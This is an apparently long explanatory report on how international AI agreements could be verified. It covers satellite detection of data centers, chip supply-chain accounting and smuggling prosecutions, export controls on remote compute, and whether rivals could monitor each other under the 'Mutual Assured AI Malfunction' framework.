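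FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but free or inexpensive pictures were enough to show that a public claim about a large building was probably wrong. If an agreement required states to declare their construction plans, similar pictures could be used to check those declarations.

The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. A map published by the local utility listed one planned substation at 150 megawatts. FAS saw another substation of about the same size and inferred that it could supply a similar amount. The utility's announcements supported this inference, since it planned to provide 150 megawatts through the new substation and was already providing 142 through the one on its map. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300.

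According to FAS, aerial photographs also exposed a permit violation at Colossus. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite picture from October shows 12.

At both sites, the analysts knew where to look. FAS considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centers without other leads, because even very large ones can look generic. The first picture of the Ajman site, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which nobody could have connected with AI. American analysts already suspected Vozrozhdeniya Island when the first pictures arrived.

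Epoch AI has found some data centers with less guidance. After reading that Amazon was building data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched pictures of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site was Amazon's by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers they had not known about. A search of a small area can therefore turn up unknown sites, at least when the owners build to a familiar design.

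Part of Meta's site in New Albany consists of weatherproof tents. Some developers also reuse existing buildings, which removes several of the usual signs of construction. OpenAI's planned site in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw grid power through a substation that already serves a Foxconn factory, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. A substation beside a data center can also be misleading, because it may serve a neighbor.

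### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of three sizes and ask what would make each stand out. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so their largest site, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, draws 10 megawatts.

A site of that size needs large water-cooled chillers or tall cooling towers on the ground, which are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers fit in roughly 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a large array of towers beside a small building is unusual.

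This argument works only if analysts can judge the size of the towers. The federal survey behind these percentages counted about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so 3 percent is more than 150,000 buildings. Most of those presumably have small rooftop units, which Koopmanschap and Barten say look different from the arrays at a data center.

Standard designs for a one-megawatt data center, which holds 1,000 H100-equivalents, use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment. A 100-kilowatt data center holds 100 H100-equivalents, which fit with their racks in a 12-meter container. The cooling units outside resemble the ordinary commercial air conditioning that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

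How much these limits matter depends on the size of the run. With 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about two years to complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 1,000 would take twenty. Few developers would wait that long. But the larger site could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days, and the smaller one in about five months. Satellite monitoring could therefore support a high compute threshold much better than a low one, but improvements in algorithms create pressure to lower the threshold.

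### A small test of automatic detection

Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10-megawatt limit partly from Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier, a program published in 2025. In its test, the classifier identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how the classifier works, how many larger sites it found, or how often it mistook another building for a data center.

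In the reported test, the classifier missed all four sites below 10 megawatts in the available sample. Four misses are weak evidence, because by the usual 95 percent standard the classifier's true success rate with small sites could still be as high as 53 percent. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail well below 10.

The perfect score for large sites is hard to interpret without knowing how many sites were tested. Ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26 percent, and thirty out of thirty with a rate of up to nearly 10 percent.

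False alarms could be a bigger obstacle for a monitor who wanted to search a whole country. If a detection program wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, it would produce about 59,000 false alarms among American commercial buildings alone. Analysts would need another source of information to decide which flagged buildings to examine.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis. They say it shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. The classifier test deserves little weight by itself, but their reasoning about cooling equipment gives the limit some independent support.

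### Infrared cameras and grid records

Infrared images could help show whether a building is operating, which is what ordinary images show least well. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an active data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. They think monitors could start using infrared satellites for this within a year.

Commercial infrared pictures have become sharper. SatVu's second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 and has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. FAS thinks heat from roofs, chillers and substations would probably be visible at that resolution, but presents this as a subject for future research. Even a clear picture of a warm building would not show what the building is for, since many factories also run day and night.

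Electricity records can also help reveal a data center, because its demand is high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other customers also have flat demand, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. A 100-kilowatt data center would be hard to pick out among millions of mid-sized customers.

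Grid records are still useful in combination with overhead images. The records may show unusual electricity use at a building that looks ordinary from above, and the images may show unexplained cooling towers at a large customer whose bill raises no suspicion. But a foreign monitor would need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and a government hiding a site could refuse to allow it.

A site that generates its own power may not appear in grid records, but on-site generation has other signs. Turbines need fuel, and their exhaust stacks are visible from above, as they were at Colossus. American owners also have to apply for air-quality permits, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Generators can also be located away from the computers. For Colossus 2, xAI placed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval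 sooner, according to Epoch AI's notes in 404 Media's article.

### Underground and underwater sites

Putting a data center underground hides the building but doesn't reduce its heat. Removing 200 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would take nearly five cubic meters of water per second. The site would also need a power supply and extensive digging. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already have methods for detecting underground construction and could use them to make secret data centers less likely.

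Once such a site is running, ground sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, as well as noise and electromagnetic emissions. Because the sensors have to be close to the site, Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites. An underground site, like the bunkers at Stepnogorsk, is also suspicious in itself, even if its purpose remains unclear.

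Even less is known about data centers on the seabed, which some researchers have suggested could be used to evade an agreement. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale that frontier training requires, and earlier work had not seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect. The study considers detection by heat, sound and sight.

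*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that satellite and aerial images, including infrared, would be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Inspections alone did not prove what the Al Hakam plant was for, but an inspector inside a suspected AI site would at least recognize the racks of chips.

### If the owner is hiding the site

The size limits above apply to owners who make no special effort to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of this range would be difficult to hide, and describe the whole question as under-investigated. They also suggest a rough upper limit on hidden capacity, which depends on how many chips nobody can trace to an owner.

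Their range includes sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete the example run in about 73 days, again with 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization. At Abilene's ratio of power to performance, such a site would need about 115 megawatts of facility power. That is more than the capacity announced for Ajman, where anyone could follow the construction on free satellite images. A hidden site this large would therefore have to look very different from a normal data center, or its owner would need a convincing civilian explanation for what satellite images showed.

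Epoch AI is more confident, and writes that the massive chillers at frontier data centers are hard to hide. The record for IT power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and the largest known site now has more than a gigawatt. A secret project to match the leading companies would have to hide something on that scale, but one meant only to cross a fixed compute threshold could be far smaller.

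None of this evidence comes from searches for sites that someone was trying to hide. Epoch AI's coverage of the world's AI computing capacity has tripled from about 15 percent in November 2025, but coverage is not a detection rate. Most of the growth presumably came from researchers working through more sites, and the missing capacity may include many data centers they could easily find with more time. In a better test, searchers would be given a region and would look for sites that their owners had tried to disguise, without using announcements or permits.

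## Counting the chips

A hidden data center needs AI chips, and very few companies can make them. A monitor could count the chips at the factory, follow them to their buyers and look for any that are missing, rather than search for buildings. UN inspectors did much the same with Iraq's growth medium.

### From the lithography machine to the server

A chip factory uses light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that use it. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. An AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the logic, and only three firms make this memory. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the logic,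 and no competitor matches its scale or yield. Firms such as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) then build the packaged chips into servers.

| Step | Main companies | What a monitor could learn from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Which factories are able to print advanced chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC | How many wafers each designer ordered, and so roughly how many chips |
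| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | How much memory each designer bought |
| Packaging | TSMC | How many AI chips left the factory |
| Server assembly | Supermicro and others | Serial numbers and the first buyer |
| Delivery | Distributors, cloud companies | The country and building where the server went |

It would be hard to falsify one of these records without falsifying the others. A designer that left 100,000 chips out of its sales figures would still have to explain what happened to the wafers, memory and packaging used to make them. Epoch AI already does a rough version of this check with public information. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a dataset of how much logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading designers use. Epoch AI compares these amounts with outside estimates of supply to test its own figures for chip sales.

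Chips are harder to track after packaging, because there are many more buyers than factories. A chip may also make several trips for testing before it reaches a data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026). Vietnam has testing facilities, so a smuggler has a good excuse for sending chips there from Taiwan.

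Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control all new production of AI chips. Monitors would track every new chip from fabrication to installation in a supervised facility, and governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else. Governments would also shut down any factory that monitors could not track, and in the worst case could halt production altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial objections, which would be considerable if the plan involved closing TSMC's production lines.

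### The material balance

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. That leaves about 4.5 million, or 22 percent. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The figures match Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents, so they are probably in that unit, and the number of physical chips would be different.

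Most of the 4.5 million chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to owners using company disclosures, media reports and analysts' published work. These sources contain far more about Microsoft than about a small cloud company, so nobody may have written about an unidentified owner. Inspectors with access to Nvidia's and the assemblers' sales records could presumably identify many more owners.

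Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". This is their judgment, and they give no calculation for it. If the Chinese chips count as traced, investigators would have to identify the owners of about 70 percent of the other 3.36 million chips to leave only a million untraced.

The paper treats this million as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is very loose. A million H100-equivalents is about the capacity of the completed Abilene site, and a secret project could do a great deal with less. A cluster of 10,000 could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. To rule out a cluster of that size by counting alone, a monitor would have to account for all but 0.05 percent of the world's chips.

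Public data is far less accurate than that. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute found in April 2026 that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. The mistake had inflated that category, and the world total, by about a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for in total.

The limit also excludes chips whose owners are known. A government could order a company to use some of its documented chips for a secret project, or move chips from a declared site to a hidden one. A monitor worried about China would therefore want to know where the 1.12 million Chinese chips are, as well as who owns the unidentified ones.

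### A growing stock

The world's stock of chips has grown quickly since Epoch AI compiled these figures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the 20.2 million figure describes the end of 2025 and the whole stock has grown at the same rate, a rough extrapolation gives about 40 million by the end of September 2026. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice the unaccounted-for million.

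Ownership has become more concentrated, which makes counting easier. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A monitor who reached an agreement with these five companies would have a record of most of this computing power.

The count still has gaps. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers five chip designers and goes back only to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, which can also do AI work.

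### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling tests how well anyone can keep track of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

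Epoch AI reached this figure by taking a weighted blend of two estimates. For the first, it added up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the result to allow for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it estimated how many dealers in China sell smuggled chips and how many chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

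The first method depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but two of them, involving Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of that total.

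Other estimates are similar, but they share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 listings for restricted chips in Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of the same model to calculate dealers' sales.

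The smuggled chips also change the material balance. Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million Chinese chips seems to cover only legal imports and domestic production, for which its smuggling report gives a similar number. Adding 660,000 smuggled chips would raise China's count to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the total. Those chips would also account for a fifth of the 3.36 million with other owners. The 9 percent roughly matches Epoch AI's separate analysis of customs records, which gives China about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

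### The main cases

The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a senior vice president, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they allegedly directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, but does not assume they all reached China.

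Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including a senior manager at Nvidia and employees of Supermicro, in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, that is about 1,000 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

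The American cases from late 2025 are also much smaller than Supermicro's. In November, prosecutors charged four people who had allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that the group shipped at least 50 H200 chips and several batches of H100s, while Epoch AI's table lists only 400 older A100s for the same case. In December, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of another US-based smuggling network. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the announcement came the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Epoch AI also counts 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global, based on a plea deal.

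### How the diversions came to light

News reports on these prosecutions say little about what first alerted investigators. In the Supermicro case, the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment became public. Prosecutors also say that the buyer couldn't have stored or used all the servers it ordered. Iraq's orders of growth medium had looked suspicious for the same reason.

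Physical inspections did less well. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the accused allegedly put dummy servers in Supermicro boxes for inspectors to find after the real servers had left for China. An inspector who switched on the machines or checked the chips' serial numbers might have discovered this, but checking every server can take a lot of work. One inspection mentioned in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) involved 2,107 servers. Nvidia also inspects some large installations. A Chinese appliance company's $120 million order was big enough to require a visit, but Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

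The allegations against Megaspeed come closest to true material accounting. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other roughly 50,000, or 37 percent, were unaccounted for. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a data center, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them went to China. Investigators can use the gap to decide where to ask questions, but they still have to find the chips.

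Trade statistics allow a similar comparison between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is large.

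C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found restricted chips listed in public documents. Chinese government procurement records showed that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth in a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Some valuable shipments had suspiciously round prices or no recorded weight. These sums are far smaller than the billions in the Supermicro case, so the records probably capture only a small part of the trade.

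These smugglers were hiding from the American government but had much less reason to hide from the Chinese one. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers there can advertise them and importers can declare them to customs. If the Chinese government were itself breaking an agreement, it could close the online shops and withhold the customs data. Monitors would then lose much of the evidence they use to estimate smuggling and would depend more on records from Taiwan, South Korea and other supplier countries.

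### Export controls in late 2026

As of September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, American rules barred exporters from selling China the A100, the H100 or Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Exporters could apply for permission to sell the less capable H20, as well as the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. The Chinese government discourages companies from buying American chips because it wants them to support domestic suppliers, but in 2026 it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

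Licensed sales could matter as much as smuggling. American officials approved sales of 879,868 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025, though the two figures use different units. The approved chips may not all have been delivered. The disclosure listed several large orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped sending these licensed chips. Licensed sales do help a monitor, because they leave a record of the buyer.

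In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to rented computing. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The new rule, in force since November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data center later starts serving such a customer.

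The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. Using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization, that many chips would take six and a half months to do a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit applies to each data center, or to several linked ones, so a customer could in principle stay under it by renting from several unconnected providers.

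The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip factories and packaging firms now need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorized status. This requirement comes closest to control at the source, because a factory has to know who designed a chip before releasing it.

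It is too early to know how well the rule works. It is interim and open for comments until January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A company challenging the rule could cite that support.

An exporter may also have trouble finding out who controls a customer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which leased or sold their chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A record that covered only the first buyer would show a sale within the United States.

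### Checking where a chip is

A register of chip locations would close much of this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements, and seven include such a register. Inspectors could keep the register accurate by visiting sites and reading serial numbers, or the chips could report their own locations.

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a trusted computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometers. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer. This would be enough to tell Malaysia from northern China. A disconnected chip can't answer, though, and someone who extracted its secret code could answer from elsewhere. Even so, if a chip stopped responding, a monitor would have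 a reason to ask for a visit.

Enforcement in the smuggling cases still relied mostly on paperwork and visits. C4ADS argues for meaningful checks on users after a sale, which suggests it considers current ones inadequate. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The disclosures would give investigators another record to compare with Nvidia's sales and Malaysia's customs data.

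### What the count can miss

Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect countries to declare most of their existing chips when they join an agreement, after which monitors would look for the rest. If no more chips leaked, monitors would need to complete this search only once. If the total stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, today's chips would make up only about 6 percent of it in three years. A developer with only old chips would have trouble matching the leading companies by then, but could still exceed a fixed compute threshold.

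China makes few advanced AI chips for now. U.S. officials estimated that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than about 200,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign high-bandwidth memory, because China makes hardly any.

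Even a small share of the chip market can supply a lot of computing. Huawei's data center at Horinger alone could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months, using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization. Memory suppliers' records could help monitors estimate how many AI chips Huawei makes, as long as Huawei depends on foreign memory and has no large undeclared stockpile. Export controls may weaken this method in the long run because they give China a strong reason to build a domestic supply chain that outsiders can't audit.

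Rented chips cause a different problem. They are counted, but the record doesn't show who uses them. Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud company that owns them, so most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use appears under other companies' names. Its smuggling estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs a scheme for identifying customers if it wants to know how China uses this computing. The new rule makes suppliers keep records of such checks, but the checks cover only the customer's identity and ownership, so a monitor would still not know what the customer was computing.

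### Compared with growth medium

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than Iraq's growth medium was. Bacteria use medium up, so inspectors could not tell from the 17 tons Iraq failed to account for whether it still had any weapons agents. A chip lasts for years and is still there after a training run. No one can grow more chips from a small sample, as a weapons maker can grow bacteria from a seed culture. A cheating state could claim to have scrapped its missing chips, but a monitor could ask to see the remains.

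Missing chips are harder to notice than Iraq's missing growth medium because legitimate demand for chips is much larger. Iraq's hospitals needed far too little medium to explain 39 tons of it. The world buys millions of AI chips, and a million missing would be only about 5 percent of the stock in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. The method works better for a single importer such as Megaspeed, where the apparent gap was 37 percent, close to the 44 percent of Iraq's medium that was missing. Monitors would do better to balance the accounts of each company and country separately than to rely on a world total.

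Both methods also require the suspected state to depend on suppliers it doesn't control, as Iraq did and the Soviet Union mostly did not. For AI chips, China is still much closer to Iraq's position, mainly because it relies on foreign suppliers for memory and for lithography machines. If it learned to make both in quantity, monitors would need access to Chinese factories to keep counting chips.

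## What can be hidden inside a known data center

A forbidden training run could also take place in a publicly known data center. Suppose a company uses a large site to sell an AI service to millions of customers, and secretly trains a model on some of the chips. This is the closest parallel in computing to Biopreparat, but with a better cover. Stepnogorsk needed a chamber for testing munitions, while a secret training run can use the same chips, cooling and power supply as the AI service.

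### Which model, what use and whose chips

Training differs from serving customers mainly in how power use changes from second to second. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. As Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, this makes the site's power demand rise and fall in a fairly regular rhythm. Serving has no such rhythm, because the mix of customer requests keeps changing. A satellite picture can't show a one-second cycle, and a monthly electricity bill averages it out.

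Average power draw gives some information about whether a site is training or serving. In the paper's simulation, training uses roughly 90 percent of peak power on average and serving about 50 percent, although the researchers chose the serving figure themselves. But an outsider who sees only a site's total power draw doesn't know how many chips are busy. A site training on a little over half its chips, with the rest idle, would draw about as much power as one using all its chips to serve customers.

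Smaller runs are even harder to notice. One percent of the chips at the completed Abilene site could do a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about two weeks. Ordinary changes in customer demand would probably affect the site's power use more than such a run would.

A company can also run a finished model for its own staff, which is neither training nor serving customers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, considers whether an AI company could hide a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing research. It argues that data centers serving weak models to the public look very similar to those running powerful AI agents internally. According to the post, it would be very hard for an analyst to notice that a company had far more computing than its public models needed, because the analyst would have to know how much people used each model and how much computing each use took.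 The post is openly speculative and rates a secret burst of progress as somewhat unlikely.

Even someone who could prove that a site was training a model wouldn't know which one. Two models of the same size and design would presumably produce much the same power pattern, even if the company meant to sell one and keep the other secret.

### Secrecy that is already legal

American companies already keep many details of their data centers from the public. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News investigation, reviewed more than 30 proposed data centers in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. A separate study found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers.

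In Mason County, Kentucky, the public could learn the purpose and size of a proposed data center before it knew who was behind the project. A man who refused to give his name offered a farmer $10 million for 250 acres on behalf of an unnamed "Fortune 100 company". Five months later, local officials said at a public meeting that the county was a possible location for a data center. Records from a regional power cooperative showed that a new customer wanted 2.2 gigawatts for a data center by 2031.

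The industry says these nondisclosure agreements protect its plans from competitors. The secrecy often doesn't last. Amazon's $3.6 billion project near Tucson, for example, became public through a leak to a local news outlet. The agreements bind local officials and landowners but don't stop satellites or foreign spies, so they are weak evidence that a company could hide a site from a government. But they make unnamed tenants normal, so a monitor can't treat one as a sign of wrongdoing.

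Tenants can also be hard to identify after a building opens. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes colocation, in which several companies rent space for their servers in one building and the landlord rarely advertises who they are. Colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI models. Shah and Feldman considered that proposal effectively dead by September 2026, although the November export rule has since introduced customer checks for some advanced chips.

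AI companies also use models internally before releasing or even announcing them. In July 2025, OpenAI revealed that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and said they answered hundreds of other open questions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had tested the model internally on about 4,000 problems and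 had not disclosed its name. When the manuscripts came out, OpenAI had set no release date for the model and nobody had independently verified the company's claims, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Even if some of the proofs are wrong, OpenAI was using a powerful model that the public could not, and the public found out when the company chose to disclose it. The evaluation would have been almost impossible to detect from outside. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If all 4,000 problems took that long, the total would be 12,000 hours, as much as 12,000 subscribers using the service for an hour each. Training the model must have taken far more computing, but that too was an ordinary use of the company's chips. OpenAI was acting legally and had no inspectors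 to deceive, so the case doesn't show how long a company could keep such a model secret if it tried.

### Can rivals watch each other's projects?

Some strategists think rival powers can restrain each other's AI projects without a treaty. The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

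The argument in "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks et al.) starts with a state that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, probably with cyberattacks and in an extreme case by bombing the data center. Each side would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

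A state can only threaten projects it knows about, and Hendrycks and colleagues think finding them is relatively easy. They write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers and could just as easily spot a giant government project in the desert. Building a large data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could interfere during construction. They also consider it implausible that AI companies could keep out a superpower's spies without years of extreme effort and the loss of many foreign researchers.

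Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, welcomes the framework but doubts that states can see enough to make it work. In his view, chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress because new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data could matter as much. A breakthrough might also come faster than intelligence agencies could recognize it. They would have to monitor many laboratories, some with several sites each, and their spying could provoke a conflict.

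Arnold, a political scientist, expects mistakes in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing project, or it might miss a powerful new model design and fail to act.

The risk of false alarms is easy to underestimate when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a state watches 100 large data centers, one of which houses a dangerous project. Its analysts recognize a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuse a harmless site 10 percent of the time. On average, they would raise about 11 alarms, about 10 of them false. If they wrongly accused only 1 percent of harmless sites, about half of their alarms would still be false.

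A defender of MAIM could reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A government might not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project with an even chance of being sabotaged. A suspicious rival could also start by asking questions or spying more closely, so a false alarm wouldn't have to lead to an attack. These are good points, but deterrence also depends on rivals leaving harmless projects alone, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

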